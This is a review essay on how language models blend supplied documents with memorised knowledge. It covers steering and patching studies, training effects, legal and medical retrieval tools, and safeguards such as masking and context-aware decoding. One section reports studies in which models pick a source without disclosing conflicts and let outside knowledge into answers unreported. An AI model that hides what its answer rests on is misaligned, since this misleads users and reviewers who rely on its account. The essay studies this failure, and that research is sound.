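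They then used patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Replacing the attention output at the last token in layers 12 to 16 was enough to turn "London" into "Paris" or the reverse. The supplied answer became likely only after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to record which source to use and later layers bring in the corresponding answer.

At layer 16, the researchers found a single direction that represented the choice between memory and the passage. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the activity along that direction to −6 for memory or +6 for the passage. The model got 83% of the questions right both ways, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction, so setting this one value reproduced most of the instruction's effect.

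The same direction also worked in versions of the model without the special training. The ordinary instruction-following version scored 73% with steering, well above its score with the written instruction. The model evidently had a way to choose between the two sources that the written instruction did not fully activate. The base version, which had no training in following instructions, scored 0% with steering alone but did very well when the prompt also included ten worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, though each model family needed its own direction.

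Across versions of Llama, accuracy was higher where the two instructions produced more widely separated values along the direction (a correlation of 0.908). This suggests that a source limit works when its wording moves the model's activity far enough along the direction for later layers to use the passage. A weaker or less familiar wording may fail because it doesn't move the activity far enough. The learned answer remains available in the model whether or not the limit works.

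The control worked best when the model could copy its answer from the passage. In the arithmetic tests, models did better when the context stated a false result for the whole sum than when it changed one step and they had to work out the rest. An insurance policy is more like the second case, because the model has to apply the policy's definition to reach an answer.

### How far steering can push

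Lou and colleagues tested steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using passages whose answers they had replaced. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the passage raised the share of responses giving only the passage's answer from 49.4% to 55.5%. Steering it towards memory raised the share giving the learned answer from 33.7% to 56.8%. For Gemma-2-9B, these shares rose from 52.6% to 65.4% and from 32.8% to 80.9%. Many answers still did not follow the passage even when the models were steered towards it.

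Supplying more evidence in the prompt worked better for Llama. It raised the model's use of the passage from 49.4% to 73.5% without steering, and steering then added only 1.3 points.

Steering with a direction learned from these simple conflicts also helped with other tasks, but by very different amounts. Llama's score on questions about deliberately false documents rose from 62% to 82%. On two tests of following written rules, its score rose only from 33.6% to 35.0% and from 14.5% to 14.9%. Applying a policy to an insurance claim requires both finding what the document contains and following its rules, so the larger gain doesn't reliably predict how much steering would help.

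One direction can control whether the model follows the source or its memory, but this does not prove that the model normally makes the choice that way. Lou and colleagues describe their direction as a useful control, and expect attention heads, feed-forward layers and the later choice of words to contribute too.

### Choosing a source without disclosing it

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) used steering where a prompt had failed. They tested conflicts between two supplied documents, so their experiments do not measure leakage of outside knowledge, but they are relevant to whether a model reveals what its answer is based on.

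The main model, Qwen 0.8B, was very small. Its activity at layer 13 around the answer showed almost perfectly which document it was using. Without steering, it answered from the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering along the layer-13 direction could raise this to 74.7% of the answers that used one document or lower it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction made almost no difference.

When the researchers then told the model to point out any conflict between the documents, it did so in only 35.3% of cases. For example, given one document that dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another that dated it to 1989, it answered "1989" without mentioning the disagreement.

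They collected 109 such failures on questions the model could not answer from memory, and steered it towards disclosing the conflict. The most effective pair of directions made it acknowledge the conflict in 46 cases, but 56 answers remained one-sided. The signal for disclosure was strongest at layer 17 before the model began its answer, while the signal for choosing a document was strongest at layer 13 as it answered. Disclosing a conflict and choosing a document therefore seem to be separate processes, so changing one does not necessarily change the other.

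If the same separation exists between a document and memory, a model could fail to follow an instruction to report outside knowledge even when some internal signal shows that it used that knowledge. That would help explain why outside knowledge enters answers without being reported, but it remains a conjecture. The disclosure experiment covers one model, and in a second small model, steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 answers.

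### What training teaches about the two sources

The training text determines how a model balances a source against its memory. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, which let them change one property of the text at a time.

Models trained on documents that mentioned each fact only once learned to recall facts but not to use a passage. Models trained on documents that repeated facts in different words learned both, because they had to predict the first mention from memory but could copy the second from earlier in the document. These models then followed a passage that contradicted their memory, even about people whose facts they had learned well, because copying had always given the right answer in training.

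This changed when the researchers altered 1% of the facts in the first paragraph of each document and left the later paragraph correct. As training went on, the models came to rely on memory when it disagreed with the passage. They also became worse at using passages about people they had never seen, and their accuracy on these ended at 31.5%. When some people were common in the training text and most were rare, accuracy rose to 84.0%, since the models still had to use the passage for the rare ones. They then relied on memory for the most common people and on the passage for the rarest.

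Real training text has all of these properties, and the result fits the stronger resistance to answer keys about famous people. It also suggests that redefining a common word will be difficult. A model's training text probably uses "flood" in its everyday sense very often, while the insurer's definition may appear only once, in the prompt.

#### Why instruction tuning can raise and then lower adherence

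After learning from general text, most models go through *instruction tuning*, further training on examples of requests and good replies. This should make them better at using supplied documents. Kim and colleagues compared two models before and after it. Pythia-6.9B followed a contradictory passage 5.3% of the time before tuning and 77.7% after, and Olmo-7B went from 38.9% to 71.6%.

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured models repeatedly during training and found that adherence to the source rose early and then fell. On one set of tests, Llama-2-7B's adherence rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The two papers are compatible, because a model can lose much of an early gain and still finish above where it started.

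Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples whose document repeats what the model has already learned, such as an overview of Lionel Messi's career followed by a question about which country he plays for. Early in instruction tuning, the model's largest errors are on examples it cannot answer without the document, so training pushes it to use documents more. Once those errors shrink, the redundant examples have more influence, and training pushes the model back toward memory because relying on it can reduce the remaining errors on those examples. The researchers proved this for a simplified one-layer model.

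Goyal and colleagues also tested the explanation on Llama-2-7B. Keeping only training examples that came with a document did not prevent the fall, but removing the quarter of those examples that were easiest for the model without the document nearly prevented it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes the problem to the scarcity of examples that depend on supplied text. Their results suggest, however, that adding more examples with documents isn't enough if the model can answer them from memory.

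When Goyal and colleagues added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the test prompts, adherence to the context still fell as instruction tuning continued, much as it had without that instruction.

Other training can have the opposite effect. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 models with more supporting documents made them better at using correct documents but generally worse when a document was wrong or missing. Fouilhé and colleagues found that training after the first stage had no consistent effect. It reduced the share of answers that came from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Whether a model has had instruction tuning is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will keep to a source.

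### A simple illustration of the competition

The following formula illustrates how the source, the instruction and memory might combine. No study has established that models compute it.

log-odds of following the source = source strength + instruction strength − memory strength

If p is the probability that the model follows the source, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). A value of 0 means a 50% chance, and higher values mean a higher chance. Suppose the source has a strength of 1 and the instruction a strength of 2.

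| Memory strength | Adherence without the instruction | Adherence with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% |

The instruction adds 2 to the log-odds and raises adherence by 22 percentage points in both rows. It looks successful in the first row, where the model now almost always follows the source, but in the second row the model still uses memory in nearly three-quarters of cases. Reaching 95% adherence in that row would take an instruction three times as strong, and no finite strength would reach 100%. So an instruction can affect every case and still leave most of the leakage in cases where the model's learned knowledge is strongest.

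Results from Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how strong real instructions are, and show that the strength varies by task. Adding "based on the given text" raised the log-odds of following the passage by about 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and 0.8 for Llama 2. But when GPT-3.5 had to identify how two people or organisations were related, the same phrase lowered the log-odds by about 0.1.

Repetition and supporting text can also increase a source's influence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating a false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model favour it over the true one in 85% to 97% of cases. A longer, coherent passage supporting the false fact increased its use in all 31 models they tested.

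#### Where the illustration fails

The formula leaves out details of wording, which can outweigh the factors it includes. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in a question-and-answer format, it chose the true capital 0% of the time. When the text instead continued "Of course, the capital of" followed by the country's name, it chose the true capital 95% of the time. They also found that putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised use of the false statement from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral-3 family.

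The assumption that an instruction has a fixed strength also leads to a wrong prediction about answer keys. If it were true, telling a model to use only the source should remove a larger share of the errors when memory interferes less. GPT-4o departed from plausible false keys less than from random ones, so the instruction should have removed a larger share of the errors for plausible keys. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, it removed a much smaller share. The model may have more trouble recognising that the instruction matters when a key is plausible, but that explanation is untested.

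Unstated leakage is a more basic problem for the formula because a rating or probability can combine the source and memory, while the formula assumes that each answer comes from one or the other. Suppose the policy and the loss report support a 40% chance that a claim is valid, while what the model has learned about such claims suggests 90%. If memory has one-tenth of the weight, the model will answer 45%. Every answer will be a little too high, though none will look wrong by itself. The twin experiment with real and invented products found small shifts of this kind.

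Long answers can also combine supplied text with memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that when models were given plenty of text, about 70% of the content of their responses came from it and about 30% from memory. The supplied text agreed with what the models had learned, so these figures do not measure how closely models follow a text that contradicts their memory.

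Extended reasoning gives a model more chances to leak outside knowledge. If it had a 99% chance of keeping to the source at each of 50 independent steps, it would get through all of them without leakage only about 61% of the time. Real steps affect each other, which this calculation ignores. Once a model writes down a remembered fact, it can rely on that fact in later steps, much as it would rely on a supplied document. This may be why step-by-step reasoning sometimes led GPT-4o to mark against the key. But a later step can also catch an earlier mistake.

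### Small models and short answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because steering and patching require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. They can observe that GPT-5 follows a false answer key much better than GPT-4o, but they can't tell why. GPT-5 may have a stronger control for choosing sources, check itself while reasoning, or do something else.

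A larger model has more knowledge to leak into its answer, but may also be better at recognising what the prompt requires. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), however, tested models on examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews labelled negative. On one set of reviews, small models consistently kept the usual labels, while large ones often picked up the reversed rule.

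The answers in these experiments are usually a name, a place or a date, so a program can easily check whether the model wrote "London" or "Paris". It is harder to tell whether a one-word verdict on an insurance claim came from the source or from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues also stopped each model after ten tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

A researcher could use patching to look for the layers that change the verdict. They would run the model on two prompts with the same loss report but different definitions of a flood, then copy activations from one run into the other. None of these studies tried patching on this kind of judgement.

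## Working tools in law and medicine that promise to stay within their sources

Lawyers and doctors usually use finished products that find the documents, add their own instructions and return an answer with citations, rather than build the controlled prompts that researchers use to detect leakage. Tests of these products show how often the answers are wrong or badly supported in realistic work, but seldom show whether outside knowledge was the cause.

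Most of these products rely on *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search program looks for passages relevant to the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its prompt as the supplied material.

### What the model developers advise

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to an older model, includes a ready-made instruction that limits the model to the supplied documents. If they don't contain the answer, the model must say so, "even if a user insists". A looser version lets the model add some of its own knowledge if it is confident and the question requires basic facts. For long documents, the guide recommends placing the instructions before and after the text.

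According to the same guide, one firm sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct the model when it misbehaves. This claim is about instructions in general, and the guide gives no figures for instructions that limit sources. It also tells developers to test their prompts. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, made many errors with false answer keys even after a firm warning.

The companies disagree about what a model should conclude when the documents don't mention something. A sample prompt from Google Cloud tells the model to treat any missing detail as "completely untruthful". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises that missing evidence should not automatically become a "no" and that the prompt should define how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's advice is better for an insurance claim. If the loss report doesn't mention the neighbour's property, Google's wording pushes the model to conclude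 that the property stayed dry and to deny the claim, although the report doesn't establish whether it did.

Google's sample prompt also requires the model to reply that the information is unavailable unless the exact answer appears in the context. No policy contains the decision on a particular claim, so a model that followed this instruction literally could never give one. This kind of limit suits lookup tasks, such as the example in Google's *Add contextual information*, which uses the short instruction "Respond with only the text provided" for a question about a blinking light on a router.

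Anthropic acknowledges that even the most advanced models can produce text "inconsistent with the given context". Besides telling the model to use only the provided sources, Anthropic recommends two ways of working with quotations. In the first, the model copies the relevant passages word for word and bases its analysis only on them. In the second, the model writes a draft, looks for a quotation to support each claim and deletes any claim without one.

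The second method should remove much of the outside knowledge that a reply states openly, such as a remark about what insurers generally do. Neither method would reliably catch the reply that applied the flood definition without its two-acre threshold, because the model could quote only the first half of the definition.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, gives no advice on restricting a model to supplied documents. The guide covers behaviours the company has noticed in those models, so the omission could mean the problem has become rarer, but the guide provides no evidence of that.

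### Three legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promised more than the model developers have. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Thomson Reuters claimed that its Ask Practical Law AI returned information only from the company's library of legal guidance.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that tool along with Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A law journal published the study in 2025, but the tests took place between March and May 2024.

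The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad:

- 80 were general legal questions, some from bar exams;
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overturned an earlier case;
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion;
- 22 contained a legal mistake that the tool should have corrected.

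The researchers marked every answer by hand, checking whether it was true and, if so, whether the cited source supported it. For example, the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports this statement. An answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for the same statement is true but, in the study's term, "misgrounded". The researchers counted false or misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined or gave no source.

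| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | False or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Without any documents, GPT-4 gave false or misgrounded answers 43% of the time. A second marker checked 48 of the responses and agreed with the original mark on 85% of them.

Ask Practical Law AI had the smallest library and left the most questions unanswered, as a tool with a strict source limit might. But about 46% of its complete answers were false or misgrounded, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

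### Which errors could be leakage

These figures do not measure leakage, because Magesh and colleagues judged the answers against the law as it stood. A tool can follow its documents perfectly and still be wrong if the search program has found an overruled case. A tool can also answer from memory, cite a real case that agrees, and be marked fully correct. The rate of leakage could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

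The researchers compared the false and misgrounded answers with the documents that each tool listed, and judged what had contributed to each error. An error could have several causes. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors and 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Other errors came from sources that did not apply, such as decisions from the wrong court. Outside knowledge was not among the categories, and the researchers could hardly have identified it, because they could see which documents a tool had found but not which passages reached the model.

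Some errors clearly have other causes. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge, probably because the search had matched the name "Luther". Westlaw misread a document it was supplied. It reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the company that ran the game.

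A statement that looks invented can come from a source. Westlaw described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, and the description seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the search program had found. Someone who checked only the rules might have taken the statement for leakage of the model's outside knowledge.

The best candidate for leakage is Ask Practical Law AI's statement that the "undue burden" standard applies to abortion laws. The US Supreme Court overruled that standard in 2022. The tool cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, one of which has the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. A model trained on decades of text about the old standard could easily make this mistake. But it could also have taken a description of the old law from one of the articles and missed the sentence saying that the law had changed.

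Lexis+ AI made the same mistake, and in its case the documents are enough to explain it. It relied on a real case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned.

Magesh and colleagues explain how leakage could happen in legal work. A general rule may have an exception for one state or one kind of case. If the training text contains far more about the general rule, the model may apply it even when the search program has supplied the exception.

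### Later tests of legal tools

The products have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research website, warns that the study seems to have tested older versions and should now be read with care. Soon after the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and repeated that it promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection".

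LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reviews several later studies. In one, the testing company Vals AI found that legal products were 78–81% accurate in July 2025, while ChatGPT with web search scored 80% and human lawyers scored 69%. These results are much better than those from 2024, but the questions and scoring differed, so the change does not measure how much the tools improved. A tool can also answer accurately from memory, so these scores do not show whether it stayed within its sources.

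A randomised trial with 127 law students supports the use of retrieval. Students who worked with Vincent AI, which searches legal documents, introduced false statements about as often as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced more false statements. The two groups also used different models, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

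The review also describes a study by Anna Guo in which products answered questions about contracts. This comes closer to testing a source limit, because the answer should depend on the contract alone. When the limit on a party's liability had been blacked out, the tools made up an answer instead of reporting that it was missing. That answer might have been based on what such contracts usually contain, or just a guess.

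Outdated memory is a particular danger in law. In a law school exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about how courts treat government agencies' decisions. The Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after o3's training data ended. A product can supply the new decision, but to avoid this error the model must still rely on it over the many older texts from which it learned the doctrine.

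### Staging cancer from a guideline

Some medical tools receive a whole guideline and apply it to a patient, much like applying a policy to an insurance claim. Google's NotebookLM answers questions from documents the user uploads and shows the passages it used. Tozuka, Johno and colleagues (2024), in *Application of NotebookLM, a Large Language Model with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave it a summary of the Japanese guideline for staging lung cancer (classifying how far the cancer has spread) and asked it to stage 100 fictional patients from written descriptions of their scans.

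NotebookLM was more accurate than GPT-4o with the same guideline in its prompt. But NotebookLM ran on a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its higher accuracy could have come from the model or from how the product handled the guideline.

*Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* (Johno, Johno and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which used only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Radiologists wrote scan findings for 100 fictional patients with pancreatic cancer. For each patient, the model had to classify the tumour, the lymph nodes, any distant spread and eight kinds of local invasion, and assess whether surgeons could remove the tumour. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

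| Setting | Patients staged correctly |
|---|---|
| NotebookLM with the guideline uploaded | 70% |
| Gemini with the guideline pasted into the prompt | 38% |
| Gemini without the guideline's text | 35% |

In the last setting, the prompt named the Japanese classification but did not include it, so the model had to apply the rules from memory. It still staged 35 patients correctly. So up to half of the 70 patients NotebookLM staged correctly may be ones the same model could stage without the document.

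Pasting in the guideline appears to have had almost no effect on Gemini's overall accuracy, though it evidently changed many of the answers. The researchers compared the two Gemini settings patient by patient, and their reported p-value of 0.743 implies that adding the text changed the model's answers from wrong to right for 20 patients and from right to wrong for 17 others. A change in answers after someone pastes a long guideline into a prompt therefore doesn't show that the model is applying the guideline properly.

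NotebookLM's mistakes also came mostly from the model rather than the search. The researchers found that the passages it retrieved contained everything needed to stage 92 of the 100 patients. NotebookLM made 36 errors on tumour class, local invasion and resectability (whether surgeons could remove the tumour), and only eight resulted from missing passages. In one case it had the right rule but confused invasion of one vein with invasion of another, and rated a removable tumour as borderline.

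NotebookLM misclassified 14 tumours of the second-highest class, T3, and put 12 of them in the highest, T4. Either a rule learned from another staging system or repeated misreading of the Japanese one could produce such a consistent error. The researchers did not investigate which it was, though they could have done so by uploading a guideline with altered criteria.

*Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging* describes a similar gain in three other models. With retrieval, accuracy on tumour, nodes and spread rose from 61% to 90% for GPT-4o mini, from 53% to 72% for Llama-3.2 and from 59% to 87% for Gemma-3. Retrieval seemed to reduce mistakes in counting the affected lymph nodes, but it did not clearly improve the next step, assigning the right class once the count was correct.

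### Citations attached after the answer

Whether the passages beside an answer prove that the tool used them depends on when the product chose them. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. Those citations can't show where the answer came from, because the system didn't use the documents to write it. Other systems supply the documents first but add the citations in a separate step.

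Westlaw may have worked in this second way in 2024. Magesh and colleagues noticed that it sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it. They suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong were the ones with no citation to check. A missing citation in such a tool is also not a reliable sign of leakage, since the statement came from a document the search had found.

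A model that writes citations together with its answer may still choose them by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered questions with five Wikipedia passages in its prompt. The researchers then added short phrases it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other passages, where the phrases had no factual context, and asked the questions again.

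When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the passage with the planted phrase in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% is the paper's headline figure, but it applies only to these planted passages and is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were attached afterwards.

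Wallat and colleagues interpret these citations as a sign that the model already had its answer and then looked for support. The experiment shows that the model will cite a passage that merely contains the right words. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken the answer from the original passage and cited the planted one as well. The researchers also acknowledge that adding text could have changed how the model reached its answer, and that they tested only one model.

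A citation is faithful in their sense only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it. A lawyer who opens the cited case can check whether it supports the statement, but not whether it influenced the model. Checking support is often enough for a question of fact, because a true statement with a supporting source is useful however the model found it. It is not enough for a judgement such as the flood claim.

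### Why product tests cannot isolate the instruction

A product's results depend on its search program, its hidden prompt, the underlying model and any checks that follow. The legal tools and GPT-4 differed in nearly all of these. GPT-4 was also told "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which may have made it answer when it should have declined. The gap between 43% and 17% is therefore weak evidence of how much a source limit contributes.

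Johno and colleagues controlled far more by using the same model in every setting, but they could not control everything inside NotebookLM. NotebookLM displayed passages with its answers, while Gemini returned only the classifications. NotebookLM may also have had its own hidden instructions to stay within the uploaded document. Its 32-point advantage over the pasted guideline could be partly due to selecting shorter passages, quoting them, or following such instructions.

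Measuring the instruction's effect would require running the same product with and without that sentence in its prompt. Canedo could change the whole prompt in question-answering tests, which made that comparison possible. Customers of Westlaw or Lexis+ AI can't edit the hidden prompt, so only the companies could run the test on these tools.

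## Other safeguards, and how to test a task for leakage

Telling a model to use only certain sources does not remove its other knowledge. Stronger safeguards hide the clues that trigger that knowledge, correct the model's word probabilities, retrain the model, or give the decision to an ordinary program. A few experiments have compared these safeguards with an instruction to the model.

### Masking names and dates

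Masking removes anything from the source that could connect it with what the model has learned. Glasserman and Lin (2023) proposed it for financial forecasts in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares, then replaced the names of the company and of products such as the iPhone with "Blahblahblah".

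A company's name can bias how a model classifies a headline. The model may draw on training data that shows what the share price did next, which is *look-ahead bias*, or its general knowledge of the company may affect how it interprets the headline, which is called the *distraction effect*. For example, "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral, but a model might classify it as good news because Google generally did well that year.

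The researchers simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. For dates within GPT-3.5's training period, masking raised the average daily return from 0.251% to 0.310% with headlines collected from the web, and from 0.107% to 0.138% with Reuters headlines. Only the gain with Reuters headlines was statistically significant. Remembered price changes could only have helped the unmasked version, so distraction must have lowered its returns by more than memory raised them.

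One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan when the headline included the name and good news when the name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. The "bad news" answer may have come from knowledge of the collapse, although the reasons the model gave were debt and the difficulty of merging the companies.

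#### Recovering the names

A model can often work out masked details. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to replace names, numbers, dates and places in transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o-mini still named the company in 66.88% of cases.

A stronger method, entity neutering, has a model mask and paraphrase a text until another model no longer recognises the company. According to an abstract on the University of Chile's website, this reduced identification to chance in a sample of over 500,000 news articles. Wu and colleagues found that it left 9.04% of companies identifiable in the longer call transcripts.

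Masking is less effective for famous companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied entity neutering to call transcripts, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter, from a transcript with all names and figures removed. A model's failure to name the company does not prove that masking worked, because the model may still recognise the industry or the economic conditions and use what it learned about them.

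#### What masking costs

Masking also removes information that the model should use. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may signal collapse at a struggling retailer but discipline at a profitable technology company. Once the company's name and the number of layoffs are masked, the two announcements look the same.

Wu and colleagues measured this loss on calls that took place after the model's training ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. The model scored each company's risk of a credit downgrade. With the full text, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. The figure was 4.7 points after simple masking and 4.9 after entity neutering. Almost 60% of the loss arose because the model interpreted the same passage differently once the details were removed, and the rest because it relied on different evidence.

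*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text instead of blanking them. The result reads naturally, but a borrowed detail could mislead the model.

In the flood claim, the insurer could mask the names of the customer and the river, but the main risk comes from the word "flood". The insurer could replace it with an invented term, such as "Event W", throughout the policy and the loss report. This should weaken the link to the everyday meaning, though a model could still recognise the definition. Small models also classified texts less accurately when codebook categories had generic names.

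### Amplifying what the source adds

*Context-aware decoding* works at the point where the model chooses each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model both with and without the source, then exaggerate the difference:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the source − α × score without the source

The scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, each possible answer gets a weight

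P(with the source)^(1 + α) / P(without the source)^α

and dividing each weight by their total gives the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose the model has to answer "Covered" or "Not covered" for the flooded garden, and α is 1. The figures are invented.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the policy | 90% | 10% |
| Probability with the policy | 60% | 40% |
| Weight | 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 |
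| Adjusted probability | 20% | 80% |

The policy had moved the model towards the right answer, but not far enough to change the verdict. The correction moves it further in the same direction.

The same correction can make a correct answer wrong. If a river floods forty houses, the model might give "Covered" a probability of 98% without the policy and 90% with it, perhaps because the policy's wording lowers its confidence. The adjusted probability falls to 62% with α at 1 and to 23% with α at 2. At 23% the verdict is wrong, even though both the policy and the model's memory support "Covered".

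Shi and colleagues report that the method improved the factual accuracy of summaries by one of Meta's early LLaMA models by 14.3%. They also report large improvements when sources contradict what a model has learned. The method requires the model's token scores, so a customer who receives only text from a commercial model can't apply it directly.

#### A comparison with masking and a firmer instruction

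Li and colleagues also tested masking and a version of this method, which they call FinCAD, in the trading experiment where a firmer date limit made backtests less useful. For the second run, FinCAD uses a prompt designed to bring out the model's memory of past prices, rather than simply removing the financial data. It also corrects more strongly on dates when the model is unusually confident about a company.

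The table shows how closely the models' ranking on old data matched their ranking in 2025.

| Safeguard | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary warning | 0.779 |
| Company names and share symbols masked | 0.547 |
| Stronger warning | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

FinCAD was the only measure that improved on the ordinary warning. The gain was modest and came from one run per condition, but it held in ten of eleven checks that each left out one model.

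In a separate test on five large companies' shares, FinCAD cut Qwen2.5-14B's simulated returns by an average of 45.4% for 2010–2020 and barely changed them for 2025. A correction aimed at remembered prices should have this effect. But nobody knows how much the model would have earned without those memories, so the size of the cut does not show how much leakage was removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage probably remains, since their prompt may not bring out everything the model remembers. The correction can also damage unrelated abilities. When its strength was fixed, one model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 21.3 percentage points.

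### Retraining the model and monitoring its activity

Training can teach a model to follow a source that contradicts its memory. Longpre and colleagues had early success with this on small question-answering models. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, a method that combines training with monitoring of the model's internal activity.

1. GPT-4o splits the source into single statements, and a program keeps those most relevant to the question.
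2. A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity as it processes each statement. It marks statements that seem to contradict what the model has learned.
3. Extra training makes the model pay more attention to the marked statements when it answers.

The researchers compared ProbeRAG with other safeguards on questions about passages with altered facts. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one. The second row uses Zhou and colleagues' wording, which presents the passage as a person's opinion and adds an instruction.

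| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 49.0% | 64.2% |
| Opinion wording and instruction | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1% | 62.0% |
| Context-DPO, training that rewards answers faithful to the passage | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 94.3% |

The instruction helped both models, but ProbeRAG helped them much more. Context-aware decoding made both models worse, slightly in some cases and considerably in others, even though the test included the conflicts it was meant to handle. Context-DPO worked well for Llama but not at all for Qwen3, so a training method that works for one model may not work for another.

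The opinion wording also failed on FaithEval, where it cut Llama's exact matches from 53.1% to 15.1%. Exact matching may exaggerate this failure because it gives no credit to correct answers in different words.

Some of ProbeRAG's gain probably comes from removing irrelevant statements, which would help with any question, not just those involving conflict. ProbeRAG also raised Llama's score on SQuAD, a standard reading test, from 46.0% to 53.3%. The probe flags statements that contradict the model's memory, but it does not check whether memory influenced the final verdict. In the flood claim, it might not flag the policy's definition as a contradiction, because the definition narrows a familiar word without denying any fact.

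#### A monitor that measured the wrong thing

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out financial forecasts that depended on memory. They used membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. When they tested which of seven small models had a given date in their training data, the scores seemed informative, reaching 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

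But the scores mostly reflected differences between the models, some of which produce higher numbers than others on the same text. After the researchers adjusted for this, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. None of their filters improved the trading results after costs, and leaving out the weakest model worked better than any of them. The researchers withdrew the claim of success they had made in an earlier version of the paper.

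#### Removing knowledge or hiding it

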